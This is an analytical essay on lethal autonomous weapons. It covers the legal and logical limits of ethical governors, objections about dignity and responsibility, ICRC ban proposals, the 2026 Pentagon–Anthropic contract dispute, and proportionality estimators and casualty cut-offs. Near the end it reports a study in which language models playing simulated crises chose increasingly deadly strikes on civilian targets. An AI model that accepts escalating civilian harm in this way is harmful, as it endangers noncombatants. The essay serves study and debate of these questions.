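Many critics would object to weapons that run on such rules even if software could translate every order into logic without a mistake. Some think machines cannot follow the laws of war, and better engineering could eventually prove them wrong. Others think nobody may hand a machine the decision to kill, even if it follows the law perfectly, so better engineering would not address their objection.

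### Why following a law is hard

Suppose a drone is watching a village street. A man in civilian clothes picks up a rifle that a dead soldier has dropped. He walks a few steps, looks up at the drone, and lifts the rifle over his head with both hands. He may be joining the fight, surrendering, or getting the gun away from his children.

In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point describes three difficulties a machine would face in applying the law to a case like this one. One, which he calls the heterogeneity problem, is that laws contain rules of very different kinds. The law flatly prohibits attacking civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The rules of engagement might add an order to fire on armed men in this street. The duty to take precautions sets a standard without specifying how to meet it. Some rules are so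 concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while a rule such as "treat people with respect" stands for countless smaller rules that nobody has written down. People sort these rules out without noticing, but a programmer has to represent each one explicitly.

The semantic problem is that the rules contain words that can be read in different ways. The 1977 protocol protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and the software would have to judge whether holding a rifle overhead expresses that intention clearly. Schieman's own example is the protocol's duty to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, which can be strict or require almost nothing, depending on how "reasonable" is read. The right reading depends on how a community uses the word, and communities differ.

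The global reasoning problem is that a soldier can rarely apply one rule alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and few readers would guess that lawyers generally take this to prohibit assassination. Rules from different authorities can also work against each other. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display the red cross, but rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Such an attack may be lawful, but it defeats the purpose of protecting the wounded. In the village, the soldier has been ordered to fire on armed men but is forbidden to attack people who surrender. To decide which rule applies, the soldier has to consider the whole scene, including what the man did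 a minute ago and whether anyone nearby is fighting.

An engineer can reply that lawyers do most of this interpretation before the mission. The ethical governor never has to interpret "reasonable", because they have already replaced the word with a distance or a waiting time. This helps in the cases the lawyers foresaw. If they didn't foresee a man lifting a rifle over his head, the only instruction that applies to him may be the order to fire.

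Schieman takes more seriously the reply that a weapon may not need to follow the law as long as it behaves as if it did, and admits to being "at least somewhat sympathetic" to it. Engineers could train the weapon on many examples of lawful conduct without writing down any rules. But he argues that it would learn, at best, something close to the ban on targeting civilians, perhaps "don't target civilians, other things being equal". Nobody could be sure which version it had learned, because people can't read a trained model's rules off its inner workings.

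He also argues that trained systems cope badly with unfamiliar situations. This argument is weaker now, because current AI models are far more general than those of 2022 and can read a rule and explain how they are applying it. But a model that cites the right rule can still get the facts wrong, as the tests on tax law showed, and its explanation doesn't prove that it will follow the rule next time. Schieman himself calls it an empirical question whether machines can overcome these difficulties, so his argument sets a demanding standard but doesn't show that no machine could meet it.

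### A proof about what no computer can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to prove something more permanent. They began with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway vehicle, and went through four versions:

1. A trolley is heading for a group of children. You can divert it, but only towards some workers. No choice is simply right.
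2. The trolley is heading for an empty track, but a villainess stands ready to switch it towards the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. In fact she has just decided to renounce evil. Holding fire is right, but you cannot foresee her change of heart.
3. She is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. Holding fire is right again, but you don't know about the rust.
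4. The villainess, who now seems repentant, has written the software for an automatic switch and hands over all of its code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train at the workers, and must release her otherwise.

People and robots can both fail in the first three versions. In the fourth, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and every possible program has exactly one right answer. Englert and his co-authors proved that no computer can find the right answer for every program.

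Their proof rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. If a perfect checker could tell whether any program would finish or run forever on any given input, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program takes another program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own code as input. If the prediction is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it is no, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about this case, so no perfect checker can exist.

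This applies to the trolley because, for any program B and input, the villainess can write switch software that counts the digits of the signal it receives, runs B on that input for that many steps, and sends the train at the workers if B has finished by then. If B finishes after 1,000 steps, every signal of 1,000 digits or more is deadly, but if B never finishes, every signal is safe. A robot that could always tell deadly switch software from safe software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A promise that her software always runs quickly doesn't help, because this software does run quickly.

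Englert and colleagues also give a military version. Terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving convoys and made them crash. An army drone lands on a suspicious convoy, inspects its code, and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

The theorem is sound, but it depends on strong assumptions. It requires the robot to be right about every possible program, including programs written to defeat it, and the paper concedes that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial. It also allows signals of any length, whereas a real switch might accept at most 100 binary digits. A checker could then in principle try every signal, although there would be about 10³⁰ of them. Most importantly, the theorem applies only when the right action depends on what a piece of software could ever do. That is not true of judging whether the man in the village is surrendering,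 or of most other decisions in war.

The proof also does not show that people would do better. Englert and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a human guard could always judge the code correctly. Their result refutes any promise of a weapon that always acts morally, but Arkin does not expect perfection. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government could misuse their result to excuse a war crime as a "provably" unavoidable error.

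### When a weapon can refuse

A weapon could hold fire whenever it cannot decide. In the convoy case, the drone could test one input after another and attack only when it finds one that causes a crash. It would never destroy an innocent convoy and, with unlimited time, it would catch every malicious one. It could never prove a convoy safe, but it would not need to in order to leave an innocent one alone. However, a hijacked convoy may crash before the drone tests the right input.

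The reply fails for the engineer in custody. The robot may hold an innocent woman forever if it waits for proof that her software is safe, but she may install a deadly switch tomorrow if it leaves her free until it finds a fault. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. A robot could then release anyone who brings such a proof, but it would still detain an honest engineer who couldn't produce one.

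Holding fire is safe when it leaves everyone no worse off than before the weapon arrived, but it does harm when only the weapon could stop an attack in progress, such as the rocket launcher's fire on the town. It can also come too late, since a missile that aborts ten seconds before impact still has to land somewhere. An enemy who learns what makes a weapon hold fire can deliberately create those conditions. These problems are mostly moral and military rather than legal, because the laws of war forbid many attacks but seldom require one.

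A more common problem is that the weapon may misclassify someone with enough certainty to fire. Suppose it fires on anyone it classes as a combatant with at least 95% certainty, and its certainty figures are accurate. Among 1,000 people it classes as combatants with exactly 95% certainty, about 50 are not combatants, and it will fire on them too. If the software classes the man's raised rifle as a threat with 96% certainty, a rule to refuse when in doubt will not protect him. This seems a more serious limit on the reply than anything that follows from the halting problem.

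### Matthias's critique of the governor

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, rejects the comparison between an ethical governor and the governor on a steam engine. The engine's owner wants a steady speed, which the governor provides. But an army wants to win, and an ethical governor that works properly will sometimes help the enemy. The army therefore has a reason to build a lenient one.

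Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who spent more than a decade as a software developer, expanded on this in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"). He said that military officials write the rules of engagement in private and the weapon's code is secret, so neither the public nor the enemy, who has an obvious interest in being treated morally, can check that the code matches the rules. He wanted public code, democratic approval, and moral software designed by independent outsiders. He also attributed Arkin's reports of success to US Army funding. The funding is a good reason to check Arkin's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Arkin's team published its format for constraints and the order of its checks, though an army would probably keep the rules of a working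 weapon secret.

Matthias also argued that rules of engagement contradict each other. His example, taken from Arkin's book, comes from the Kosovo conflict. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects, and another made enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. Matthias read the second rule as including airliners. This is one of his weaker points, because in Arkin's governor a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the weapon would spare any airliner it recognised.

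Matthias is more persuasive about conscience. He thinks the governor leaves out dissent because it treats ethics as correcting deviations from a standard. Soldiers can refuse an immoral order. Some Germans did so under the Nazis and saved lives, and some soldiers refused to shoot at their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. Arkin could answer that his governor would also block such an order, because its permanent rules forbid attacks on civilians whatever the mission orders are. But two authorised people can change those rules, and in a dictatorship the dictator would choose both of them.

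Matthias grants that a robot might behave better than a soldier if all his conditions were met. But he doesn't believe real armies will ever meet them, so his objection is more about institutions than about machines.

### Dignity and the responsibility gap

People who think machines should never decide to kill often appeal to human dignity. A soldier can recognise the target as a human being and feel the weight of the decision, while a machine compares sensor readings with a profile. On this view, an army that lets a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object, even if the target is lawful and a soldier would have fired too. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and making the weapon more accurate does not address it.

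One difficulty is that much of the killing in war already happens without such recognition. An artillery crew shelling a map square never sees the people in it, and it's not clear that killing them this way respects their dignity more than killing them with an autonomous drone. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the crew at least chose to fire at that place at that moment, or can accept that shelling violates dignity too. A harder case is a drone that would spare ten civilians whom soldiers would have killed by mistake. Anyone who still objects to the drone has to explain why the way it kills other people matters more than those ten lives. A deontologist may answer that dignity can't be weighed against numbers of lives, and the disagreement is then about which moral theory to accept.

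The responsibility gap is a different objection. In a 2007 paper called "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for such deaths, and then considered who that could be. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes act unpredictably. The commander sent it out but didn't choose those victims. Punishing the machine would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can fairly take the blame, it is wrong to use the weapon.

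Matthias compares the responsibility gap to an earthquake that destroys a building whose builders followed every regulation. Nobody is at fault, and a machine that learns for itself can likewise do harm that no one could foresee. He thinks civil law could handle such harm by treating the machine as an insured legal entity, much as it treats a company. Insurance would cover the damage but leave the question of guilt unresolved, and he doubts that machines will be able to bear guilt in the near future.

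Armies can reply that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk, as an officer does with artillery that sometimes falls short. Arkin's design also requires a person to take responsibility before the weapon may use lethal force. That identifies someone to blame, but Sparrow questioned whether blaming that person would be fair. Written constraints do narrow this responsibility gap. If the governor allows an attack because someone set "near" at 10 metres, investigators can find the entry and ask who made it. When trained image-recognition software mistakes a surrender for a threat, they have less evidence of who was responsible, because no one wrote a rule that caused the error.

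### The Red Cross case for a ban

An ICRC position paper (2026) combines the moral and practical objections. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, its surroundings trigger the strike, so the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck". The user therefore cannot make a judgment about the particular person who dies. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* identified the type of target as perhaps the most important factor, because concerns about human agency, dignity and responsibility are most acute when a weapon targets people directly.

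This reasoning leads to a partial ban. Under the ICRC's 2021 proposals, as summarised in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target human beings, and regulate the rest. On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

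Such a ban would protect the man with the rifle completely, since no autonomous weapon could select him. It would do less for the people at the farmhouse, because a drone could still target the rocket launcher, and the strike would kill the crew and perhaps the family inside. The ban covers only what the weapon aims at, so states would still need rules to protect people near the target. It would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

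### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, replies that critics should compare machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it never has to fire before checking its target. It feels no anger, fear or desire for revenge. It could carry better sensors and combine information from many sources before firing. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes.

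His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

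About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

These figures are disturbing, and they support Arkin's claim that soldiers fall well short of the standard, but they don't show that machines come closer to it. They are self-reports from one war, and many concern attitudes. "Mistreatment" here meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, so we can infer little from it about how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. Arkin gives no comparable figures for machines. He lists software that can reliably tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to be solved, and says it is too early to know whether the effort will succeed. The known battlefield incidents, such as the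 drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, are too few and too poorly documented for anyone to calculate an error rate.

A fair test would put soldiers and machines in the same situations and count wrongful attacks by each. Even if the machines had a lower error rate, they could cause more wrongful deaths in total, because an army may attack more often when its weapons are cheap. If soldiers wrongly kill one person in 2 of every 1,000 attacks, 10,000 attacks lead to 20 wrongful deaths. Machines with half that error rate would cause 100 if the army used them for 100,000 attacks.

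Some of the advantages Arkin lists also don't require autonomy. A pilot in Nevada who flies a drone over Afghanistan is in no danger and can wait before firing. Arkin answers that distance can numb people to killing. But he also cites a well-known claim that only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed in one Second World War study had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure. If it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill has saved many lives. A machine without fear or anger would also lack that reluctance unless someone programmed it in.

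Matthias objects to the whole comparison. Every shop has some shoplifters, he says, but nobody proposes that only machines should go shopping. The analogy is a little unfair, since killing a civilian is much worse than shoplifting, and a large enough reduction in wrongful deaths would be a strong reason to use the machines. The dignity argument and Sparrow's objection would still need answers, because neither depends on how often the machine is wrong.

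### Limits outside the machine

Armies and governments can also restrict how people use a weapon, so that its software has less to do. The ICRC points to limits on time, area, task and surroundings. A weapon that may operate for one hour over empty sea needs far fewer rules than one that circles a town all day.

Another option is to require a person to approve every attack. This largely answers the objections about dignity and responsibility, if the person has enough time and information and is free to refuse. Matthias calls the human in the loop a diversion, because some robots locate a gunman by the flash of his weapon and shoot back at once, and they would be useless if they had to wait for a person's moral judgment. He is right about weapons like that, but a drone that has watched a farmhouse for ten minutes could usually wait for an answer, unless the enemy has jammed its radio link.

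Companies that sell AI to armed forces can write limits into their contracts, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over such limits. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 that prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

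Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

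The courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, not whether suppliers should limit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's defenders can argue that elected governments should set military policy, and that a company's private rules are no more democratic than the secret rules Matthias complained about. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a seller may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

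A supplier's limit covers only that supplier's products. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work elsewhere. The limit may also be temporary. Anthropic objects that current systems are too unreliable, and unlike the dignity argument, that objection would no longer apply if the systems improved enough.

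## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

A strike can pass the yes-or-no test of every outright ban in international humanitarian law and still fail the proportionality test, which compares civilian harm with military advantage. To make that comparison itself, a weapon needs an estimate of the harm, a value for the target, and a rule for weighing one against the other. Engineers have mostly taken that rule from consequentialism.

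### The governor's harm estimator

When a proposed attack has passed the ethical governor's prohibitions and obligations, a component called the collateral damage estimator works out whether it would do too much harm. Arkin's team gave each target a "military necessity" from 1 to 5 and used a table to set the harm the weapon may cause:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
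|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The team made these values up for the demonstration and called them "purely hypothetical". It didn't specify how many deaths count as "low" or "medium", so the table can't be used to decide whether killing a family of four would be low or high civilian harm in a strike on the rocket launcher beside the farmhouse. The table sets no limit at level 5, so an officer who gave a target that rating would in effect remove the proportionality check. IHL has no such exemption for important targets.

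The estimator also needs to know what each weapon does. The team published these figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Danger radius, soldiers | Danger radius, civilians | Danger radius, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

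These numbers are hypothetical too. A real bomb harms soldiers and civilians over the same distance, so the doubled radius for civilians is presumably a safety margin.

The estimator then searches for a way to attack:

1. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would work and discards any that would break a prohibition. For each of the others it estimates the "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly troops.
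3. It keeps the position with the least carnage. If the table permits that much, the aircraft attacks from there.
4. If the table forbids it, the estimator starts again with the next most effective weapon. When it runs out of weapons, it cancels the attack.

In the team's second simulated scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The orders require attacks on convoys, and the target has a necessity of 2, so the table permits only low collateral damage. The estimator picks the GBU-12. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects, or the apartment block, where the harm would be too great for a target of this value. Every available position puts some civilians at risk, and the estimator settles on one that spares both buildings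 but may kill the people in the taxi.

The hospital would be safe at any level of necessity, but the apartment block is safe only because the convoy isn't very important. At level 5, the table would allow the aircraft to hit the apartment block.

### Why the search does not minimise harm

The estimator searches for the least harmful release position for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that fits within the limit. In the convoy scenario, the aircraft also carried four Hellfires, which the estimator never evaluated because the bomb was already within the limit. By the team's figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times smaller than the bomb does. Each Hellfire has a 20% chance of success, so if the four chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

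A commander could reasonably prefer a 90% chance to a 59% chance, so the bomb was not clearly the wrong choice. But the estimator would have chosen it even if the alternative were nearly as effective. Suppose the aircraft also had a missile with an 88% chance of destroying the convoy and no risk to the taxi. The estimator would still select the bomb, because it evaluates the option with the 90% chance first and the expected harm is within the acceptable limit.

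That is hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon. It also falls short of double intention, the team's stated principle for this step. Double intention is Michael Walzer's stricter version of double effect. It requires an attacker to make an active effort, and some sacrifice, to reduce civilian harm, but the estimator gives up effectiveness only when the table requires it.

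The repair is easy to program. The estimator could check every weapon and choose the least harmful one that has a minimum chance of success. Somebody would have to set that minimum. If it is 85%, the aircraft fires the missile and the people in the taxi live, but if it is 89%, the aircraft drops the bomb.

### Deriving the weights from simulations

Officers would have to fill in Arkin's table by hand. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, looked for a way for software to work out the trade-off. The three researchers, at the University of New South Wales, had partial funding from the US Department of Defense. They focus mainly on testing, in which software puts a weapon through far more simulated situations than a commander could judge individually. People would approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose from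 a short list of options afterwards. In between, the software needs weights to combine the measures. The researchers add that an autonomous weapon could use the same methods in its own simulations to decide whether to fire.

Their example has two scenarios and two measures. "Force protection" approximates the military advantage of attacking. "Proportionality" is higher when the weapon has a better ethical case for attacking. They drew 300 samples for each combination:

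| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The software multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results. The scenario with the higher total is more favourable for using the weapon. The weights come from the variances, which measure how much a score changes between situations, on the reasoning that a measure that hardly changes gives a tester little information.

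For each measure, the software first works out what share of the variance falls in each scenario. For force protection the shares are 7.0/9.5 = 0.74 and 2.5/9.5 = 0.26. For proportionality they are 0.2 and 0.8. Akay and his co-authors then propose three ways to turn shares into weights:

- **Information content.** The software calculates the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.576 for force protection and 0.500 for proportionality. Each weight is that measure's part of the total, so force protection gets 0.576/1.076, or 0.54.
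- **Expert comparison.** An expert states in advance what the shares should be, here 0.7 and 0.3 for force protection and 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality. The software calculates how far the simulated shares p are from the expert's shares q, using Σ p log(p/q). With logarithms to base 10, the distances are 0.0014 and 0.0193, and the measure with the larger distance gets the larger weight.
- **Data-only comparison.** The software adjusts each measure's entropy by a term that depends on the entropies of the other measures, with no input from an expert.

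The choice of method reverses the ranking:

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 | Scenario 1 |
| Expert comparison | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 | Scenario 2 |
| Data-only comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 | Scenario 1 |

To find where the ranking flips, let w be the weight on force protection and set the two totals equal:

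15w + 4(1 − w) = 8w + 10(1 − w)

This simplifies to 13w = 6, so the break-even weight is 6/13, or about 0.46. The software ranks Scenario 1 higher when the weight is above that value and Scenario 2 higher when it is below. The information-content weight is only 0.08 above break-even.

Two of the methods agree on Scenario 1, but their agreement is weak support for it. With only two measures, the data-only formula gives both the same score, the sum of their entropies minus one, so each measure gets a weight of 0.50 regardless of the simulation results.

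The information-content method also seems to weight measures in the opposite way from what was intended. Akay and colleagues say a measure should get less weight if its variance is similar for every course of action, but the formula gives it more, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. In the example, force protection has the more even split and gets the larger weight.

### Two odd results

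Akay and colleagues state that if casualties are high in all the scenarios, and so vary little, they should have less weight in the decision. This is partly right, because if every plan would kill about 40 civilians, the death toll doesn't help anyone choose between the plans. But if the plans would kill between 38 and 42, the principle gives less weight to the four lives that depend on the choice because 38 other people will die under any plan. And if every plan kills about 40 people, perhaps nobody should attack, but the software can't recommend holding fire unless that is one of its options. The published formulas don't carry out the principle, since they use only shares of the variance, and those stay the same if all the variances shrink in proportion.

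The comparison with the expert also produces an odd result. If the expert had predicted the force-protection shares exactly, as 0.74 and 0.26, the distance between prediction and simulation would be zero, so force protection would get a weight of zero and proportionality a weight of one. If the expert had predicted both measures exactly, the software would have to divide zero by zero. The weight therefore depends on how far the expert's predictions were from the simulations, which has little to do with how much either measure matters. This might be useful in testing, since engineers should look closely at whatever they failed to predict, but it is a poor way to decide whether to fire.

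The researchers anticipate part of this criticism, accepting that importance in their statistical sense differs from what a person would call important. They argue that human judgement has already entered through the utilities, the scores that the software averages. A decision-maker must first approve both the range of each measure and its use as a fair proxy, so that more important measures have larger ranges.

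This defence depends heavily on the choice of scale. Doubling all the proportionality scores raises their averages to 8 and 20 but doesn't change the shares of the variance, so the information-content weights stay at 0.54 and 0.46. The totals become 11.78 and 13.52, however, and Scenario 2 now wins. A commander who approved a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10 would have doubled the importance of proportionality, perhaps without realising it. The paper defines utilities as running from 0 to 1, yet its example reports averages of up to 15. The data are synthetic, so no real decision depended on them, but a working system would need someone to check its scales as carefully as its weights.

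Adding the two scores also departs from the law. If the proportionality score already compares harm with military advantage, as the legal rule does, adding a force protection score counts the advantage twice. A high enough force protection score can also offset a very low proportionality score, whereas in law an excessive attack is unlawful however much it would help the troops.

### Casualty thresholds in military doctrine

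For years US forces used a much simpler calculation, in which planners estimated how many civilians a strike would kill and compared the estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. With a cut-off of five, a commander could approve a strike expected to kill four civilians but had to ask someone more senior to approve one expected to kill six. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the cut-off as an internal rule for when to seek higher approval, not a legal standard.

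Defense Daily traces the cut-off for civilian deaths to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. An armed Predator drone had found Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, leaving a house in Kandahar with four other people. The Air Force team was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it and forbade the strike. Omar drove away. According to Peter Gersten, who ran the Predator operations cell that day, commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance to get strikes past the lawyers. With a cut-off of six, for example, they could go ahead when four possible civilians were present.

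The cut-off varied widely. It was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, according to Drinkall, reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. A cut-off of zero is stricter than IHL requires. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, points out that cut-offs also reflect strategy and the need to keep public support, so they don't show what an army thinks the law requires.

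Gersten's account also raises doubts about the higher approval. During the war against Islamic State, he would sometimes phone General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, at night to ask for a cut-off of 15. He says Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Those requests may all have been reasonable, but with no refusals in Gersten's account, it is hard to tell whether needing Austin's approval limited what he could do.

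People who worked to protect civilians were divided about cut-offs. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, told Defense Daily that a low cut-off made commanders think about the people on the ground and that harm fell when the cut-off was lowered. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought a cut-off of zero backfired because it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Lattimer reports a concern that an upper limit obscures the duty to keep harm as low as possible. With a cut-off of five, a plan that would kill four civilians and a plan that would kill none both pass. Arkin's estimator has the same defect because it stops searching once the harm is within the limit.

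A cut-off also depends on an accurate estimate of civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, says planners used old census figures and that the Pentagon didn't compare its predictions with the number of people who died. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know they were inside, and a cut-off of one civilian death would not have stopped it if the estimate had been zero.

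The Pentagon dropped cut-offs in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful. It later adopted a broader approach, and Myers (2023), in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*, reported a department-wide policy on civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked on that approach, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Checking an automated harm estimator against real strikes would require records of that kind.

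Israel has reportedly used much higher limits. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation by +972 Magazine, says the Israeli military accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative, and that some of its systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building. The figures come from the magazine's sources. JINSA, a US advocacy group, defends Israel against the related criticism that it took fewer precautions than in earlier conflicts. It argues that the earlier precautions went beyond what most law-abiding countries do, and that those conflicts are not comparable to a ground war against 35,000 to 40,000 fighters.

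Israel's bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 is better documented. The strike was meant to kill a Hamas battalion commander and destroy tunnels, and Airwars counted at least 126 civilian dead, 69 of them children. An Israeli spokesman said the collapse of nearby buildings could not be avoided. Lattimer replies that if planners meant to destroy the tunnels, they could foresee the collapse and had to include the people inside the buildings in the expected civilian harm. He concludes that Israel accepted several times more civilian deaths than the United States or Britain did in any operation against Islamic State. Totals for the whole war are weaker evidence, because the law applies proportionality to each attack. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* adds that ratios of civilian to combatant deaths often rest on guesses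 about who was a civilian, based on age and sex.

Drinkall has adapted the cut-off to measure AI models. In 90 simulated crises, language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta played six invented countries and chose their actions from a list. Every strike on a civilian or partly civilian target carried a fixed death toll based on past attacks, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average toll of the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them. The 2025 models are now out of date, and the measure mixes the question of whether a target may be attacked at all with the question of how much civilian harm is acceptable, since an attacker may not target a working civilian hospital whatever the toll. But it does measure how much harm a model will accept, which nobody can determine by reading its code.

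### Whether lives and advantage can share a scale

Lattimer writes the legal test as an inequality, with expected civilian harm on one side and the anticipated military advantage on the other, and says the two are "not commensurable". Suppose a program estimates that a strike on the rocket launcher would kill four people and that the military advantage is 7. It can't subtract one number from the other without first inventing a common unit for deaths and military advantage.

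Even civilian harm has no agreed unit of measurement. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult. If they are right, harm to two parents and two children in the farmhouse counts for more than harm to four adults, and the program needs a number for how much more.

A common unit wouldn't end the disagreement either. Even when both soldiers' and civilians' safety is measured in lives, armies differ over how much danger their own troops should accept to spare civilians. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Israel consistently shifted risk from its forces onto civilians in Gaza. The Australian example shows how much can depend on the rate of exchange. One point of force protection makes up for 1.17 points of proportionality with the information-content weights and 0.08 points with the expert-comparison weights.

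Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a number. The law asks what a trained and competent commander would reasonably decide in the circumstances, and she argues that this judgement is meant to be difficult because of what is at stake. She also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. If a commander sees an estimate of four deaths on a screen and then learns that neighbours have taken shelter in the farmhouse, she may raise it to five or six when ten would be more accurate. Dorsey is writing about software that advises people. An autonomous weapon would avoid anchoring, but only because it leaves out the commander's judgement.

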